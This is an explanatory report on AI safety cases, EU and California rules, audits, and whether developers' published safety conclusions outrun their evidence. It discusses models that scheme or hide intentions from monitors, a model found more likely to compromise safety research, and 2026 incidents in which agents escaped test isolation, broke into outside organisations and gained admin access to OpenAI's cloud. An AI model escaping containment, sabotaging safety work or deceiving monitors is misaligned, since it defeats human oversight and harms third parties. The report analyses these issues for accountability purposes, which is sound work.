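To rank doubts this way, the developer needs a probability for each. The Delphi method is an established way to get such estimates. A panel of experts gives estimates, sees a summary of the group's answers, and revises its estimates over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. They stopped when the estimates were close enough together, or after five rounds, and gave more weight to the instances that changed their answers least.

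The panel's first test used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened, even though some of the human forecasts used more than six months of extra news. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

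Good calibration does not require much insight. If 40 per cent of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers "40 per cent" to every question is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a likely event from an unlikely one. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than those on Metaculus, so part of its advantage may have come from caution. The panel also answered general questions about the world, which don't show how well it can judge a safety argument. Fifty instances of one model have the same training, whatever roles they play, so they may all overlook the same thing.

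Barrett and colleagues then gave the panel eight defeaters from the hacking template. The panel rated seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent likely to be correct, including a 67 per cent chance that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. The estimates varied by only a few points when the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, so the method is consistent, but its answers could still be wrong. The seven ratings are also too close together to give a developer much help in choosing which defeater to address first. Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the case would remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

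### Greenblatt's argument that high assurance is unlikely

The panel gave its lowest estimate, 19 per cent, to the possibility that models scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims of their own while appearing to cooperate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers this risk one of the main reasons developers are unlikely to produce convincing safety cases for very powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He suggests that a high-assurance case for such a system might have to show that the total chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is below 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. He puts the chance that AI companies will make such a case at less than 20 per cent if a company builds and uses one of these systems within four years.

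Part of Greenblatt's argument is about security. The developer would have to protect the model's weights against the best-resourced operations of the most capable governments, and he thinks no company is likely to achieve that in four years.

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 15 per cent chance that all the evidence about scheming will look favourable, including the model's design, its behaviour, and experiments on other models. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at about 3 per cent. To get from there to 0.25 per cent, the developer would need another argument that cuts the risk roughly thirteenfold. It might argue that its controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the model were scheming. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 40 per cent chance that controls could not reduce the risk tenfold without making the company uncompetitive, and a 25 per cent chance that they could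 not reduce it fourfold.

These estimates fit Greenblatt's overall conclusion. If the favourable evidence and the tenfold reduction are independent, the chance of getting both is 15 per cent times 60 per cent, or 9 per cent. If controls always worked when the evidence was favourable, the chance would be 15 per cent. Even then, a tenfold reduction would fall slightly short, and the developer would also have to solve the security problem. A research breakthrough could open another route, but Greenblatt thinks one is unlikely in the time available.

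But Greenblatt's figures are personal judgments, and his conclusion about scheming depends a good deal on the starting probability. He says that experts two to four times as optimistic as he is would still not expect to rule scheming out confidently. Yet if favourable evidence left one of them with a probability of 0.75 per cent instead of 3, a threefold reduction would be enough to reach the target, and he estimates that controls have about a 75 per cent chance of providing a fourfold reduction. The conclusion depends just as much on the target. With a limit of 5 per cent, his 3 per cent would already be low enough. He agrees that a safety case with that limit would be more feasible, though he thinks it would probably still need the same level of security. His security argument is therefore less sensitive to these assumptions than his argument about scheming.

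Greenblatt also expected developers to carry on without a high-assurance case, partly because few had said publicly that it might be right to slow down. Developers' public statements have since changed. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was pacing its work, including by pausing internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. However, Greenblatt thought a pause long enough to produce a high-assurance case would have to last many years, and he would not want a relatively responsible company to pause that long alone. Where a company would go ahead anyway, he prefers plain risk analysis to a safety case.

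### Have AI researchers borrowed the method properly?

Safety engineers have a different complaint, that AI safety cases pay too little attention to how a model was developed. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers have since used them to follow a system from first design to retirement. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have kept the name but lost much of the method. They say most AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy and treat a model as safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the argument for its safety. A full safety case for Heron would also cover choices such as which dangerous material to leave out of the training data.

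Feakins and colleagues also found a flaw in the hacking template. It offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. Barrett and colleagues' expanded version shows how a developer could fill that gap, but also how doubtful the missing steps can be.

AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the method's record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The most serious charge from Feakins and colleagues is that researchers cannot rely on that record if they leave out the techniques those industries use. This is a good reason not to credit AI safety cases with that record, but it does not show that they are useless. Developers would instead have to show that the cases improve their own decisions.

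Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that safety cases can help developers show decision-makers that a system is safe, though they acknowledge open questions about method. Feakins and colleagues object to the paper's proposal to write separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. They also read the paper as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They believe the opposite may be true, since a company needs good habits more when it handles a powerful and poorly understood model.

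Developers could reply that even an imperfect case exposes its assumptions. Barrett and colleagues say that structured arguments state their assumptions more explicitly than unstructured ones, and their seven-day example supports this. A system card that said only "we can respond quickly to new attacks" would give a reviewer nothing to check, while the structured version includes a claim that nobody will cause a delay. But the structure helps only with assumptions that the writers or their critics thought of, and only if someone is prepared to act on them. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form to approve.

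They see the same worry in Greenblatt's criticism, which they summarise as a call for developers to collect evidence instead of writing safety cases. They reply that the purpose of a safety case, in established practice, is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That answers his complaint about method, but Greenblatt also doubts that a company would stop if it could not make the case, and better technique would not change that.

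### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier AI training. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It attributed the difficulty to the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An engineer can learn a lot about a new aircraft from the previous one, but a more capable model may behave in ways its predecessor never did, so evidence from the earlier model may not apply to the new one.

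The technical guidelines cover containment, monitoring and alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as intended. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set limits beyond which work must stop. It also wants to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.

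*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by the journalist 卜, describes how staff should challenge a safety case. Someone from another team writes a dissent report on any weaknesses in the argument, with an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the argument holds. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected training if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

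The dissent report gives OpenAI a routine way to look for defeaters, although Barrett and colleagues would also bring in outside critics. The guidelines also partly address Feakins and colleagues' criticism, because they apply while a model is still in training. But The Indian Express reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so they still separate the stages in the way Feakins and colleagues criticise.

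thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the full set of guidelines a good aspirational list and far better than current practice. He doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and worried about the reliance on lists of known risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident even when safeguards stop it. A developer that counted only successful attempts could mistake a model that keeps trying to escape for one that never does.

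In November, OpenAI still said that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. For now, it relies heavily on isolating and monitoring models. If a model that can escape isolation can also deceive the monitor, a safety case built on both safeguards is weaker than their separate test results would suggest.

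## How do laws and regulators deal with uncertainty about AI safety?

The two main sets of rules for frontier AI, in the European Union and California, let the developer decide how much risk is too much and how sure it must be before it releases a model. But they require the developer to write down its reasoning, and they hold it responsible for what it wrote. The European rules require far more detail about the developer's doubts, though most of that detail goes to the regulator rather than the public.

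### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk that the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, and signing does not prove compliance.

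Under the Code, a developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report includes every test result that helps explain the risks, how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If Heron failed a hacking task 300 times, the AI Office could read five of those attempts and see whether Heron nearly succeeded or stopped because a tool crashed. The developer must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, describe the limits of its safeguards, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators.

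To justify accepting a risk, the developer first defines risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. In the Model Report, the developer then explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and how it decided to proceed. If it cannot conclude that the risks are acceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict the model, and assess it again before going ahead.

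The developer also has to leave a safety margin between its evidence and its limit. The margin must allow for the model improving after testing, for tests that underestimate the model, and for safeguards that people get around. Suppose Heron's developer sets a tier that starts when a model can complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and Heron completes 45 per cent. The developer expects better tools to add 10 points over the next year, and its tests of earlier models fell about 8 points short of what users later achieved. It should then plan for a score of about 63 per cent, which is above the tier's threshold.

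Samwald and colleagues name the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one source of uncertainty to consider. Developers therefore have a reason to record their past predictions, because without that record they can only guess at the 8 points. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so one developer could choose 5 points and another 20 on the same evidence. Developers can also express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so a rating as vague as "very low" could satisfy the Code, although the AI Office would see the reasoning behind it.

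The Code says internal and outside testers should have enough time, and gives 20 business days as adequate for most risks and methods. If a developer looks for a qualified outside evaluator and cannot find one, it must treat the lack of outside testing as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its report. It normally submits the report by the day of release, but can send the full version up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends the justification without delay. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can remove commercially sensitive details from this summary. The public version could therefore sound more certain than the report sent to the regulator.

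### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models and demand corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's models, a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

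The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Office sent some of the most advanced developers questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent more than 30 companies a separate set about copyright and training data. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety from more than 30 companies, which conflicts with Mondaq's account of who received which questions. Arab 48 also noted that the requests did not in themselves establish a breach.

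Companies risk a fine if they send incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the AI Office can test a model itself if their answers are insufficient. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it. Independent testing could matter more than the fines, because a regulator that can only read a Model Report may spot gaps in the argument but can't find an ability that the developer's testers missed.

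### California's ban on misleading statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, created the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of its duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include these summaries in a system card. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

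None of these duties requires a developer to give a probability, state its confidence or leave a safety margin. The main rule about accuracy bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how it manages that risk. The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

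The exception applies only if the developer's belief was both sincere and reasonable, so it does not cover careless overconfidence or deliberate misrepresentation. If Heron's developer sincerely believed that 300 failures on one task proved the model harmless, a court could still find that belief unreasonable. If most competent testers would have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, the exception would probably protect the developer even if the conclusion was wrong.

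Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version, described in another Assembly analysis, would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from large developers, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

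The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no mechanism to verify whether companies keep their commitments, and that SB 53 does not require companies to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk they find in a model already in use. The law itself imposes no such duty, but a developer that promises in its framework to reduce such a risk can be penalized for breaking that promise. Proving a breach may depend on employees, who can now report materially misleading statements about a developer's framework to the authorities, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

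### A candid sentence and a vague one

Suppose Heron failed all 300 attempts at the hacking task, but its testers used only one set of tools and think there is a 15 per cent chance that it is over the company's threshold. The company could publish this sentence:

"Heron failed all 300 attempts, but we tried only one set of tools and think there is a 15 per cent chance that it is over our threshold."

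Or it could publish this one:

"Our evaluations did not indicate that Heron poses an unacceptable level of catastrophic risk."

Three months later, an outside researcher gives Heron better tools, and Heron succeeds one time in five. The company's best defence would be the candid sentence, because it disclosed the weakness that the researcher exploited. But investigators could also check the figure in that sentence. If they found a message in which the testers had told executives the figure was 40 per cent, the published 15 per cent would look misleading.

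The vague sentence is harder for the Attorney General to disprove because it describes what the tests indicated, and the company decides what counts as "unacceptable". It could still mislead readers if the company knew its tests were weak, but SB 53 does not specify when leaving out a known weakness makes a true statement misleading. A flat claim that Heron cannot carry out the attack would be the riskiest option. The law therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to avoid false certainty than to choose candour over vagueness.

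Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about this incentive. One argued that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and another replied that a law could always add to them. A commenter also argued that the penalty does more good than harm if developers have to disclose enough detail. SB 53 requires "summaries" without specifying how detailed they must be, so much depends on how strictly the Attorney General reads that word. In the EU, the vague sentence could appear in the public summary but would not be enough for a Model Report, which must include the test results, elicitation methods and samples.

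Regulators also have to decide how soon developers must report incidents, because the earlier a developer reports one, the less it knows. The EU's Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved, even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model led to the breach. The first report can have gaps if the developer records them, and the developer must send updates at least every four weeks. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a usual deadline of 72 hours.

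### How OpenAI turns these duties into a process

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU's Code. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

The Code requires safety margins, and OpenAI gives precautionary classification as its example of one. This gives staff a rule for doubtful cases, but does not tell them how much doubt is enough to apply it. OpenAI also makes its Irish subsidiary legally responsible for compliance with the Code, and that subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

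Elsewhere, OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's:

| Subject | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must test the model, with limited exceptions | "May" contribute to the assessment |
| Six-monthly update for the most capable models | Required unless the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools are unchanged, or another exception applies | OpenAI decides whether one is needed, and may skip it if capabilities have not "materially" changed |
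| Harmful manipulation | Developer must define measurable risk tiers | Approach is "exploratory", with no tiers listed |

These differences do not prove that OpenAI is breaking the Code. The AI Office receives the full framework, which may be stricter than the public one, and OpenAI separately commits to updating a Model Report whenever its reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. But a reader of the public document cannot tell whether OpenAI has stricter rules that it hasn't published. The missing tiers for manipulation also show how hard it is to comply when the science is immature. OpenAI could invent a measurable threshold to satisfy the Code, but readers might then think the company knows more than it does.

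### How public bodies describe their own uncertainty

Governments also face this uncertainty when they test models themselves. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, and said that more of either could have changed their conclusions. A developer that cites a government test as evidence of safety should repeat such caveats, because an institute that finds no serious danger in a short test has not certified the model as safe.

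Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code, also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Samwald and colleagues recommend the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully. They tell developers to consider current trends in AI research and adoption when identifying risks, as well as harms that have already occurred. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

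### What an outside auditor could certify

Auditors could check private evidence that the public never sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that they verify developers' safety claims and also judge their practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | What the audit can support | Status |
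|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater confidence, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
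| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at the first level might confirm that a particular version of Heron failed the hacking task 300 times under stated conditions. At the second level, the auditor could also look at how executives used that result and whether they followed the company's framework. Neither audit could rule out that the developer had hidden a worse result. An audit can therefore catch overconfidence at a much lower level than it needs to reliably rule out deliberate misrepresentation.

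Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. For example, an auditor's approval of Heron might lapse when the developer gives it new tools. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, which could gain from more demand for such work. But Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards against conflicts of interest, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and limits on companies' ability to shop for a favourable auditor.

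President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that also includes outside auditing. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord goes further on auditing than SB 53, which requires developers only to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its value for judging uncertainty also depends on what each company lets its auditor see. An auditor who reads only documents the company selects can check whether they are consistent, but not whether the company left out its worst results.

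## Are published safety conclusions firmer than the evidence behind them?

Often they are. Outside reviewers have repeatedly found that the tests in developers' safety reports do not justify such certain conclusions. Some still think the conclusions are right, but for reasons the developers did not give. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also learned that their models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, which contradicted assumptions behind the tests.

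Overconfidence can be discovered in two ways. First, a reviewer may notice that a conclusion does not follow from the tests the developer reports. If Heron's system card shows the model beating experts at most biology tasks and then concludes that it cannot help a novice, the argument is missing a step. The developer may have unpublished evidence that supplies it, so the reviewer has shown only that readers have no reason to be as sure as the company is. Second, an assurance may prove false. If the developer stated its doubts, one false assurance is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because about one in twenty claims made with 95 per cent confidence should turn out wrong. If the developer gave no probability, nobody can work out how overconfident it was.

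Estimates of rare disasters are the hardest to check. Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at one in 1,000, but the true figure is one in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99 per cent at the developer's figure and about 90 per cent at the true one, so ten such years would barely distinguish a good estimate from one that is ten times too low. Even at the higher risk, the absence of a catastrophe would become surprising only after about 300 years, and developers replace their models every few months. Outsiders have to check narrower claims, such as how a model scores with better tools or whether a test environment was cut off from the internet.

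### Outside readings of the reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compared the conclusions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with their published test results in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He did not rerun any tests. He found that the companies usually failed to explain why their results, many of which seemed to show strong capabilities, meant that a model was safe. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain how it knew that they could not already do so. It also judged that its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, although one had solved 70 per cent of them. OpenAI did not say what score it would have considered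 dangerous.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, and repeatedly pointed out that the model was weaker than Opus 4. But a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. A commenter on the post defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can do well on them and still be of little practical use. That may be true, but a company that relies on this argument has to make it in its report.

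Stein-Perlman gives the example of Meta, which ruled out dangerous hacking abilities in one of its models. Other researchers then repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the model's score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman thought the model was still not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not established that. He acknowledged that he had picked his examples of weak elicitation selectively, because companies publish too little for a systematic study.

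*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offered a more systematic way to read the reports. It is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist includes whether the developer gives a sample question, explains how testers elicited the model's abilities, and says which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

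Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, then applied it to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They scored each test separately. For most tests, two of them judged the report independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. On its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies could not have followed STREAM, which did not exist when they wrote these reports. But Reed and colleagues had deliberately chosen reports that were among the most detailed available.

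All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. In particular, none specified concretely what evidence would show that its conclusion about the model's abilities was wrong. Without such a condition, a developer can dismiss each new high score as not high enough to change its conclusion.

Reed and colleagues also found that accurate numbers could mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which they chose one answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, but not that the easier one might hide progress. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human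 experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

Greenblatt made a similar complaint about Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. He agreed that the model was probably below the company's thresholds, but said he would have been much less sure if he had read only the card. His confidence came partly from METR's tests and partly from assuming that the model was not much more capable than earlier ones. The card gave no threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and on biology the model came extremely close to the limit in the trial that mattered most. Greenblatt still thought Anthropic was probably evaluating its models better than other companies were. He suggested that Anthropic could reasonably admit that good evaluation was too hard and that it was making its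 best guess.

In 2026, researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without testing the models themselves. According to their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because these depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings Anthropic does not offer to the public.

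Simula's most serious criticism was that Anthropic's card reported an important finding too quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers called the card's treatment of this finding the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. The finding's importance depends on the starting rate, since a sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and whether test material had leaked into training.

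In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Developers commonly release the questions for an ordinary benchmark but withhold the protocol for a test of weapons-related abilities, often with good reason, since the protocol could help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose confidential review for papers that rely on sensitive evidence. If even that is impossible, they would not let researchers use the evidence to claim that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

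### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

One objection to all these readings is that the company might have had better evidence in private. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report helps answer it, because METR saw some of that evidence. METR reviewed the section in which Anthropic called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". The concern is that models able to do most research work could speed up progress in AI, weapons and other fields so much that they upset the global balance of power, or that people lose control of them.

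Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of its models covered by the report, could not yet replace one of its entry-level researchers and was therefore far from automating all of the company's AI research, which Anthropic used as an early indicator for other fields. But most of the company's tests could no longer support this argument. Anthropic reported that the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. In another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher only if it had scored below 0.6. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, but had low confidence in that estimate.

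The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better software and tools could enable the model to fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, which it defined as a probability above 50 per cent. Five had initially answered differently. After contacting them, Anthropic wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

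In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In the original version, METR objected that one of the five participants had never directly given the answer Anthropic attributed to them. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to say that one participant had not answered directly and that the other fifteen had put the chance below 50 per cent. It dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to make clear that the answer was missing.

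METR's main objections to the reasoning remained. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as any chance below 50 per cent. METR also doubted that staff could judge such probabilities well, since its own experiments had shown how hard it is for people to estimate AI's effect on their work. It thought Anthropic had overlooked a danger short of full automation, which was that progress could accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering and experiments while people only set the direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI research would become automatable before other dangerous kinds of research.

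METR had smaller complaints about the wording and the follow-up. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with the people who gave worrying answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard to change their minds, but METR had received only summaries of those conversations.

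METR judged the reasoning separately from the conclusions:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant problems | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant problems | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from this model automating research is very low | Significant problems | Agrees |
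| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR said that if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk rating. Anthropic's private material made the risk look lower, but to agree with the rating METR also needed its own tests and the months in which people had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Those months of use could not have supported the rating when Anthropic first published it. The rating therefore fits the definition of overconfidence, even though METR believes it was correct.

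The survey's main weakness is that its answers don't show how likely each person thought it was that the model could replace a researcher. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would give the same answer as 16 who put it at 1 per cent. Their agreement is also weak evidence of what their colleagues thought. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, none out of 16 would be compatible with about 17 per cent of its technical staff holding the opposite view. A perfect survey of the whole company would still measure staff beliefs about the model, which may differ from what it can do.

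Such a survey is better at flagging a possible risk than at ruling one out. In his criticism of the Opus 4.5 card, Greenblatt argued that even a quarter of staff thinking a model could do a junior researcher's job would be considerable evidence that it could. In the later survey, five of the 16 people (31 per cent) at first gave answers suggesting that it could, although some may have misunderstood the question. Staff can also identify specific weaknesses, which Anthropic could ask about again with each new model. They said that Opus 4.6 could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording, and an answer option for people who put the chance below 1 per cent.

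METR was not fully independent in this review because Anthropic could veto publication and redact sensitive information, though it did neither. The companies that participated in METR's industry-wide assessment of the same period, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had no right of approval, but METR cautioned that the arrangement "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

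### Test environments that were not sealed

Developers often switch off some safeguards when they test hacking abilities, to learn what the underlying model can do. Anthropic said after the July incidents that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. A developer who says a test is isolated is therefore making a safety claim, which may turn out to be wrong.

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it still described its tests as running in a "highly isolated environment" with very limited network access. But the company already had evidence against that description. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents (models that act on their own over many steps) reach the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The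 on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI admitted in August that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The team that saw agents on the internet in May did not need to predict an attack on another company to know that the isolation had failed. Still, hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and on-call staff may have had many other alerts.

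OpenAI was more careful in an update on 28 July. It wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion in its review to date. In August it reported that its agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. The July statement was not simply false, because it included the words "to date", but anyone who took it as an all-clear would have been relying on an unfinished review.

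Anthropic made a more basic mistake. It told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environments, meant that they did. Neither company noticed. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these runs and dates the earliest to April.

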